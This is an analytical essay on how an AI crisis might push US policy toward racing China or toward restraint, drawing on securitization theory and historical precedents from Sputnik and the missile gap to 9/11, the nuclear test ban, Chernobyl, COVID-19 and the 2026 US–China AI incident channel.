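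Sears's cases are too few to show that language itself affects whether leaders cooperate. Rivalry may cause leaders to talk about national security and separately prevent them from cooperating. If so, persuading a president to talk about humanity instead would achieve little while the rivalry lasted.

Other researchers explain the same failures differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines the atomic energy debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They argue that anyone who speaks for humanity ends up challenging the system of sovereign states, so policymakers tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. That could happen even between friendly countries, since the climate negotiations took place as the Cold War was ending.

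*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why countries still have nuclear weapons. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity, and by the time most people recognised the danger, the weapons had become hard to give up. Nuclear war is also fairly unlikely in any one year, so each government can leave the problem to the next.

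The author thinks AI might follow the same path. An AI crisis could bring the recognition that was missing in 1945, but perhaps only after hospitals, armies and payment systems had come to depend on the technology. It would at least make it harder to put off dealing with the danger.

### How the "AI race" became an argument

People have used the phrase "AI race" both to warn of danger and to argue for moving faster. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, contrasts that warning with Amodei's later support for winning the race.

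By 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was using the idea to demand speed. It warned that the United States would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade if it did not act, and that delay would pass the risk to the next generation. According to The Cairo Review, AI researchers had meanwhile proposed controlling access to computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Washington applied this proposal only to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

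Technology companies then used the race to argue against regulation at home. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece published before President Trump returned to office, reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign through the American Edge Project. The group called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. The investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favoured regulation changed their tone when he mentioned China. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation, in order to preserve American technological dominance.

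This doesn't quite fit the theory. Buzan and his co-authors expected people to invoke survival to get exceptional measures, and the export controls arguably qualify. But the companies invoked survival mostly to keep the government from doing anything new at home.

It is harder to say whether the argument worked. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Their persistence is some evidence that it does, but Congress has many other reasons for failing to pass technology laws, and Andreessen had an interest in sounding persuasive. The industry also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. State legislators aren't responsible for national defence, which may help explain why states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has not.

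### Whether safety advocates should use security language

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* divided people who worry about AI. It called superintelligence "a matter of national security" and said the United States "must win". It uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, though it also discusses the danger of losing control of AI.

Critics who draw on Sears object that such language helps create the race it describes. Once officials believe that national survival depends on having the best AI, they may race against a rival who has barely started. The United States similarly continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed. Officials who see AI this way would also find it hard to give up some of their lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires. The scientists who wanted international control of the bomb lost influence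 once the security establishment took charge, and AI safety researchers could lose theirs in the same way.

Supporters of security language reply that nothing else has persuaded Washington to do enough. Defence officials have influence with Republicans who dismiss AI safety as a left-wing cause, and they know how to protect secrets. If China will never agree to restraint, a well-guarded American programme with a comfortable lead may be the safest option. This is a reasonable argument for protecting model weights, but Congress could require that through ordinary legislation without declaring a race.

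Sears instead proposed a policy of "existential security" to protect humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power. For example, a government that claimed to act for the whole species could demand to inspect every large AI data centre in the world.

The two kinds of security also overlap. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that a state that ignores threats to civilisation undermines its own survival. An AI safety campaigner could therefore tell Congress that uncontrolled AI threatens the United States, without presenting China as the enemy. This argument only has to persuade Americans, and it still supports rules for American developers. It is probably the most practical choice for a campaigner who wants restraint, although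 opponents could reply that American rules won't stop a dangerous Chinese model.

Some advocates would rather avoid emergency language. Buzan and his co-authors also preferred, in the long run, to move issues "out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary political bargaining. Ordinary politics produced California's incident-reporting law, but it probably would not produce an international moratorium. After nine days without card payments, other people would use the language of security even if safety advocates did not.

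### Whose acceptance counts

Critics of securitization theory most often complain that its founders never explained who the audience is or how to tell when it has agreed. Wæver has accepted that the term needs "a better definition". The problem is worse for claims about threats to humanity. Balzacq and colleagues note that Buzan and Wæver themselves came close to calling the audience for such claims impossible to identify.

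One reply is to look for what Balzacq and colleagues call the "enabling audience", the people whose agreement lets the government act. They also distinguish moral support from formal permission. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for invading Iraq but obtained a vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* makes a similar distinction between an audience that the law creates and one that politicians believe they must persuade.

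This makes the theory much more useful for an AI crisis, because each response has a different enabling audience. A crash programme needs money from Congress, and a law on testing needs the approval of Congress and usually the president. But officials issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic without a vote in Congress, and they can add a Chinese developer to the Entity List without one too. A president could therefore take several steps against China before the public had accepted any description of the crisis, whereas a law restraining AI would have to wait until a much larger audience was persuaded.

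The theory is also poor at prediction. If analysts recognise success only after an audience has agreed, they can explain any outcome afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied successful cases, which makes it hard to learn why attempts fail. In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) identifies two competing views within the theory, one in which the word "security" has power of its own and another in which its effect depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances.

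Thierry Balzacq proposes studying those circumstances. The same warning may succeed or fail depending on the speaker's position, the listeners' experience and recent events. In an edited book on securitization theory, Balzacq puts the audience, the context and the surrounding institutions at the theory's core, so that researchers can test it against cases. This improves the theory, but Balzacq and colleagues admit that most studies still sort contexts into types without showing which features change the result. Vuori (2025) finds scholars still divided over whether to study the causes of securitization or its effects. The theory is a good guide to what to watch in an AI crisis, but it can't be used to calculate the odds of a particular outcome.

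### Institutions and official vocabulary

Another group of critics thinks Buzan and his co-authors paid too much attention to speeches. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services turn issues into security matters through databases, watch lists and daily routines, often without a dramatic announcement. Even policies that seem exceptional, such as holding zones for migrants inside airports, often rest on ordinary laws. Balzacq accepts much of this criticism and defines securitization as a set of practices that includes images, emotions and policy tools as well as words. This broader definition fits the slow growth of chip controls better than the original, but it makes it harder to say when securitization has happened, because the measures no longer have to be exceptional.

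In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) study what institutions do with a threat after accepting it. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then mapped which terms appeared near each other, using a moving 15-word window.

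Their score for a pair of words compares how often both appear in the same window with how often they would by chance. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 and "health" in 50. The two words would share about 5 windows by chance. If they share 25, the ratio is 5, and the score is log₂ 5 divided by −log₂ 0.025, or about 0.44.

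| Texts | Word most closely linked to "safety" | Score | Approximate uses of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | 83 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 1 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 9 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that the three therefore govern different things under the same name, which hinders cooperation even when governments want it.

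The European result is solid, but the American one is weak. A word that appears once is counted in 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so its link with safety seems to come from only one or two sentences. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the American texts. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the sample is a poor guide to how the present administration talks about AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may partly explain the finding that Chinese policy merges them.

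Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do and that their study covers only a short period. They also did not measure whether the texts present the danger as AI itself or as a foreign country's AI, the distinction that matters most after a crisis. Their pessimism about cooperation may go too far. Washington and Beijing did not have to agree on what safety means before they agreed on an incident-reporting channel in 2026, though the channel does require some common idea of what an incident is.

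## Sputnik, the missile gap and 9/11

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unexpectedly good AI model in January 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", expecting it to push the United States into a race as many people believe the Soviet satellite did in 1957. Sputnik, the "missile gap" that politicians announced soon afterwards and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are probably the best-known American examples of a shock that led to acceleration, but the history of each is more complicated.

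### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit. The satellite was harmless, but Americans worried that a rocket able to lift 184 pounds into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to Washington. The Soviet Union had announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that August.

Officials had less reason to be surprised than the headlines suggested. Both countries had promised to launch a satellite during an international scientific programme that ran until the end of 1958. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of a 2024 book on President Eisenhower, explains that in September 1956 an American Army rocket flew high enough to launch a satellite, but the Army had orders not to try. Eisenhower's administration had assigned the satellite to a separate Navy project so that work on it would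 not interfere with work on missiles.

Most Americans took the news of Sputnik calmly. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, describes the social psychologist Donald Michael's review of the early polls a year later. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 percent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 percent thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months. Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

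Some of the polls Michael cited covered only one state or a couple of cities, and other results suggest more concern. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". But people can think a rival is ahead without panicking, so these findings don't really conflict.

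According to NASA, the alarm built over several days as politicians and journalists worked out what the satellite meant. Eisenhower tried to stop it. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and that nobody had ever considered the American programme a race. But he also admitted wishing the United States were "further ahead" with missiles. He gave two reassuring speeches in November and planned a third, but had a mild stroke before he could deliver it.

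His opponents had reasons to disagree. Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and demanded an investigation. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings and later warned that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Both men were leading candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. Scientists and defence companies saw a chance to get more money. Wernher von Braun, who ran the Army's missile agency, heard about Sputnik while showing the incoming defence secretary around, and promised on the spot to launch a satellite in sixty days.

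American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed that its ICBMs were still at an early stage of testing. Eisenhower therefore had better evidence than his critics, but he could not publish it without exposing the flights. A president could face the same problem after an AI crisis if spies had learned that Chinese models were weaker than Americans feared.

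A secret report then added to the pressure. In April 1957 Eisenhower had asked a panel, the Gaither Committee, to study shelters against nuclear attack. Its members went well beyond this and warned in November that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. They wanted another $3–5 billion a year for defence. Their findings leaked to the press within weeks. Eisenhower eventually accepted an increase of about $2 billion, which he thought unnecessary.

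The government also created several new institutions:

| Measure | Date | Days after Sputnik | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential science adviser | 7 November 1957 | 34 | Little |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | 7 February 1958 | 126 | About $520 million at the start |
| Law creating NASA, the civilian space agency | 29 July 1958 | 298 | About $330 million for the first year |
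| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 | $1.6 billion over four years, as first proposed |

Some of this was under way before Sputnik. The education secretary, Marion Folsom, had already decided to emphasize mathematics and science more, because disputes over racial segregation had blocked the administration's bills to build classrooms. Sputnik gave his plan a national security argument, and Congress passed it fairly easily after replacing the proposed scholarships with loans. NASA grew out of an aviation research agency founded in 1915.

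Eisenhower did not want a civilian space agency at first. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders in February 1958. His science adviser persuaded him to accept one, partly because senators were already proposing their own agencies. Both chambers passed the final bill creating NASA unanimously. NASA's spending reached about $5.9 billion in 1966, after President Kennedy promised to land people on the Moon.

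Michael thought that officials in Washington had judged the public mood from the newspapers and overestimated the public's fear. Congress could make a similar mistake after an AI crisis. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI safety rules even if development slows down, but members who followed only the loudest commentators might conclude that voters wanted a race.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American intelligence had made a similar mistake earlier, the "bomber gap", when it estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. Soviet pilots had encouraged the error by flying the same planes repeatedly over foreign observers at an air show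 in 1955. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories couldn't be building so many bombers, analysts kept the figure of 500 but decided that the country must be building missiles instead.

The forecasts came down over the next two years but were still far too high. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, includes a comparison of the official estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

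| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies | Joint forecast as a multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 | About 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 | 35 to 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 | About 7 to 9 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 | About 4 to 5 |

Each military service had a financial interest in the estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for a bigger budget. In another estimate later in 1960, the Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, predicted about 50. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data without meaning to mislead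 anyone.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe the high numbers. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, as Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Khrushchev preferred to wait for a better one.

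American analysts then had to prove that suspected Soviet missiles did not exist. The U-2 could not photograph the whole Soviet Union, and as long as some territory was unseen, Air Force officers could insist that the missiles were there, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*. Satellites largely settled the argument. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

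In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September their next estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut this to between 10 and 25. It also predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and predicted about 250.

By then the missile gap had helped to elect Kennedy. Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* quotes him telling voters in 1960 that "we are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". Official estimates then did show a gap, but Kennedy preferred the Air Force's alarming figures to the lower ones from Eisenhower's officials. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, McNamara told reporters that there was no sign of a gap. Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of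 the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Kennedy later joked in a secretly recorded meeting that he was one of the "patriotic and misguided" people who had spread the myth.

Kennedy went on building missiles anyway. According to the publisher's summary of Preble (2004), *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, two extra appropriations in his first months raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent. In autumn 1961, when officials knew that the Soviet force was small, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched Polaris missiles by 1967. All the long-range nuclear forces in the plan would cost $31.3 billion over five years. McNamara expected the United States to have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, against 200 to 400 Soviet ones.

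McNamara had reasons for building more missiles that did not depend on a gap. He wanted enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and still destroy a long list of Soviet targets, and he worried that the Soviet Union might build faster later. He also rejected the Air Force's request for 2,600 Minuteman missiles. He argued that a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union would be "almost certainly infeasible" and might provoke an arms race. But in a 1967 speech, "Mutual Deterrence", he admitted that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

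Proving that China had no secret AI lead could be harder than counting missiles. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the models inside it are. American AI companies know the technology well, but they would gain from government money, so Congress would have good reason to seek a second opinion. By the time better evidence arrived, the companies and agencies that had received the money would have found other arguments for keeping it.

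### The laws and spending after 9/11

On 11 September 2001, hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress needed no persuading that this was a crisis, and officials named the culprits within days.

The best-known response was the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the government wider powers to intercept communications and to share what criminal investigators learned with intelligence agencies. JURIST's *History and Inception of the USA PATRIOT Act* gives the final votes as 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

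The Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) records a speech in which Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained how the Senate had moved so quickly on the bill. Leahy and Attorney General John Ashcroft exchanged proposals on 19 September. Ashcroft testified for an hour and three-quarters the following week but did not answer the committee's written questions before the votes. Senate leaders then skipped the stage at which the committee would normally amend the bill, and the Senate passed its first version 96 to 1 on 11 October. The next day, House leaders dropped a version that their own committee had revised to protect civil liberties. The ACLU complained that they replaced it with text agreed in the early hours of that morning.

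Officials could write the law quickly because many of its ideas were old. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman had proposed letting the government use emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. The Senate rejected the proposal largely along party lines, and Ashcroft, then a senator, voted against it. The 2001 law defined domestic terrorism in much the same way as Lieberman's proposal.

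Congress set some of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, although the administration had tried to remove the expiry date. In 2006 Congress made most of them permanent. Bush had also secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without warrants and to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

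The attacks also led to new rules for American companies. Before 9/11, private firms hired by the airlines screened passengers. On 11 October the Senate passed an aviation security bill, its second major security bill that night (PBS, 2001). Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), put federal employees in charge of screening, and required stronger cockpit doors and inspection of all checked luggage. Congress had also approved up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees for the airlines in September.

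The Patriot Act also gave the Treasury regulatory powers against money laundering, as the Center for Homeland Defense and Security notes. Banks had to verify their customers' identities, run programmes to detect laundering and stop dealing with foreign shell banks, which had no physical presence anywhere. In 1999 regulators had withdrawn a similar "Know Your Customer" proposal after more than 200,000 people objected. The House's October 2001 bill left out the money-laundering rules, but the Senate insisted on them.

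So the attacks helped supporters of regulation as well as supporters of surveillance. Both groups had proposals ready and could say that these would have made the attacks harder to carry out or finance.

Other responses took longer. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, mostly by combining 22 existing agencies. Bush had opposed the idea until that June, much as Eisenhower had opposed a civilian space agency. Military spending grew for years. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* calculates that it rose by more than 80 percent after inflation between 1960 and 2020, and that well over half of the increase came in the decade after 9/11, when the country was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

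### How closely these cases resemble an AI crisis

| | Sputnik | Missile gap | 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shock | A rival's success | A rival's supposed lead | Nearly 3,000 deaths |
| The opponent | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union | Al-Qaeda |
| Proposals already waiting | Science education, an Army satellite | New missiles and submarines | Wider wiretaps, bank rules |
| Agreement among leaders | The president resisted the alarm | The parties disagreed | Almost complete at first |
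| New limits on American industry | None of note | None of note | Airlines and banks |

Agreement among leaders seems to have affected the speed of the response more than its direction. Eisenhower argued against a race, but it went ahead anyway, more slowly and with less spending. After 9/11, with Bush's approval at a record high, hardly anyone in Congress wanted to vote against a security bill.

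Whether the attacker is foreign may also matter. In April 1995 an American, Timothy McVeigh, killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City. Senate leaders skipped the committee stage then too, but the resulting anti-terrorism law took a year. Congress may have acted faster in 2001 because the enemy was foreign, although the much higher death toll could explain the difference by itself.

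The launch of an impressive Chinese model would be comparable to Sputnik, but it would not in itself be an AI crisis. The missile gap resembles a dispute over how far ahead China is. Such a dispute could follow an AI crisis, especially if Chinese technology were involved, and could last much longer than the crisis.

An AI attack on the power grid would look more like 9/11. Al-Qaeda turned American airliners into weapons, and Congress imposed new rules on the airlines even though the blame fell on foreigners. If foreign attackers used an American AI model to cause a blackout, Congress could regulate AI developers in the same way.

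However, the rules of 2001 did not stop Boeing from designing better aircraft, and no foreign rival gained much when American airlines strengthened their cockpit doors. Al-Qaeda was not competing with the United States to build anything. A rule that delayed each new AI model by six months would face Bessent's objection about China. The 9/11 precedent is therefore better evidence that a crisis would bring rules against misuse, such as identity checks on customers or better protection of model weights, than that it would bring rules that slow development.

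None of the three cases combined large-scale harm to Americans with a close technological rival. An AI crisis might, and Congress would then face both the pressure to compete that followed Sputnik and the pressure to tighten security that followed 9/11. It could impose security rules on AI companies while paying them to move faster, as it regulated the airlines and gave them money in autumn 2001.

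### Were the cases chosen because they ended in acceleration?

A fair objection is that people remember Sputnik and 9/11 because the government did so much afterwards. Three cases picked for their outcome can show how a shock leads to acceleration, but not how often it does.

Other shocks led to restraint. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led regulators to suspend new operating licences and tighten safety rules. Both shocks came during the Cold War, but people blamed the product or the company responsible for it. Even a crisis between the superpowers could end in restraint, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, less than a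 year after the Cuban missile crisis.

An accident caused by an American company's AI would probably resemble Three Mile Island more than Sputnik. The main difference from Three Mile Island is that nobody in 1979 could plausibly say that stricter reactor rules would let the Soviet Union win a decisive race.

Sputnik is also weaker evidence for the acceleration camp than its fame suggests, because nobody in 1957 was proposing restraint as an alternative. The satellite hurt nobody, so Congress had no reason to consider safety rules for American rockets.

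## Crises between rivals that led to restraint

While Washington argued over Sputnik in the autumn of 1957, other Americans were campaigning to stop nuclear weapons tests. They got part of what they wanted in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. The agreement is probably the best historical evidence that a frightening event can lead bitter rivals to restraint, but it took years to reach and didn't restrict most of the arms race.

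### From Castle Bravo to the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

The American government played down the danger and went on testing. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Vice President Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense", and the Soviet premier embarrassed Stevenson by praising it. Stevenson lost heavily, and at that point Bravo seemed to have changed nothing.

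But the campaign against testing kept growing. India's prime minister had called for a halt within five weeks of Bravo, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis then began collecting baby teeth and found that they contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that children absorbed mainly from milk. About 20 percent of Americans had supported a test ban in 1954, and by 1957 about 63 percent supported an international one.

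The United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. They could not agree on inspections, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. The United States soon did too. In October, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever built, at about 50 megatons.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made American and Soviet leaders want more restraint. For thirteen days the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which began working on 30 August. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24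 September.

The negotiators succeeded partly because they gave up on the hardest problem, a ban on underground tests. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own aircraft and instruments.

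The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967 and the Soviet one until about 1986. Some Soviet officials had concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they must never again face the United States with so few missiles, so the crisis helped produce both the treaty and a larger arms race. The treaty still reduced fallout, because the two countries that had produced the most moved their tests underground.

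More than nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. If an AI agreement took as long, the technology it covered would be very different from the technology involved in the crisis.

### Chernobyl and the duty to report

A much faster agreement followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials said nothing in public for more than two days. Then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement.

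Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, both superpowers signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October. It requires a government to tell other countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about any accident that might affect them, including when and where it happened and what was released.

The convention was easy to accept. The IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, and a government gives up little by reporting an accident that foreign instruments can detect anyway. The Soviet government also wanted to repair its reputation. The convention left governments free to decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

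It also set no rules for building or running reactors. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's three other reactors, and the last of them closed only in 2000. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and carries no penalties. A promise to share information could similarly come within months of an AI crisis, but it would be weak evidence that limits on developers would follow.

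### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

COVID-19 is a closer match in one respect, because many Americans blame it on a Chinese laboratory. It killed more than a million people in the United States, and nobody has established where it came from.

Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Swabs from the market contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs, but nobody has found an infected animal there. The rival theory is that the virus escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related bat viruses, partly with American money. China has withheld records that might settle the question, but no public evidence shows that the institute had the virus before the outbreak.

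American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of covid-19. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the CIA and the Energy Department do so with low confidence. Several other agencies leaned towards natural infection. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, though it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

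Politicians and the public didn't wait for certainty about where the virus came from. By 2023 about two-thirds of Americans thought it had probably come from a Chinese laboratory. That March Congress voted without opposition to declassify intelligence on the question. Missouri sued China and won a $24 billion judgment in 2025, after China declined to take part in the case. The White House website now has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19".

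Blaming China does not always lead to a race. The United States eventually restricted its own research on dangerous viruses rather than expanding it, beginning with work in China. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in China and other countries of concern. In 2023 the department cut off the Wuhan institute from funding for ten years.

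At home, the United States took longer to limit disputed "gain-of-function" research, which can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Washington had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, after accidents at American laboratories, and lifted the pause in 2017. The Biden administration wrote stricter rules in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that went further.

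The order directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and in others with inadequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research within the United States until officials had written a new policy. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order did not ban privately funded experiments, but it required officials to propose a plan to govern them. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

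The suspension came more than five years after the outbreak and covered only federally funded work. Still, it is an example of Americans blaming China for a disaster and restricting their own laboratories anyway. Many critics thought the research was dangerous wherever it took place, and American money had paid for some of it in Wuhan. Americans might think the same way about an attack that used a Chinese model distilled from an American one.

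The comparison has an important weakness. Few people thought the country with the most dangerous viruses would dominate the world. The government did accelerate vaccine development, but it could do so while restricting gain-of-function research. The danger and the defence would be harder to separate with AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

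On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, an idea borrowed from the Cold War. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

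President Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the plan at a three-day summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short published terms, in which both governments agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November, and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

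None of this limits what a developer may build or yet creates a duty to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The 1986 convention was more precise on the first two points.

In late November there was still no public sign that the channel was working. On 18 November, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the two presidents might discuss setting it up that week in Shenzhen. The article describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a possible model. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in 1987, and they keep a line open around the clock.

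After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also opposed global AI rules during the trip, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The administration evidently believes it can talk to China about accidents while racing it.

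The channel might also fail when it is needed. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister. Beijing declined and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Thorbecke would rather see companies and researchers exchange safety information directly, before anything goes wrong.

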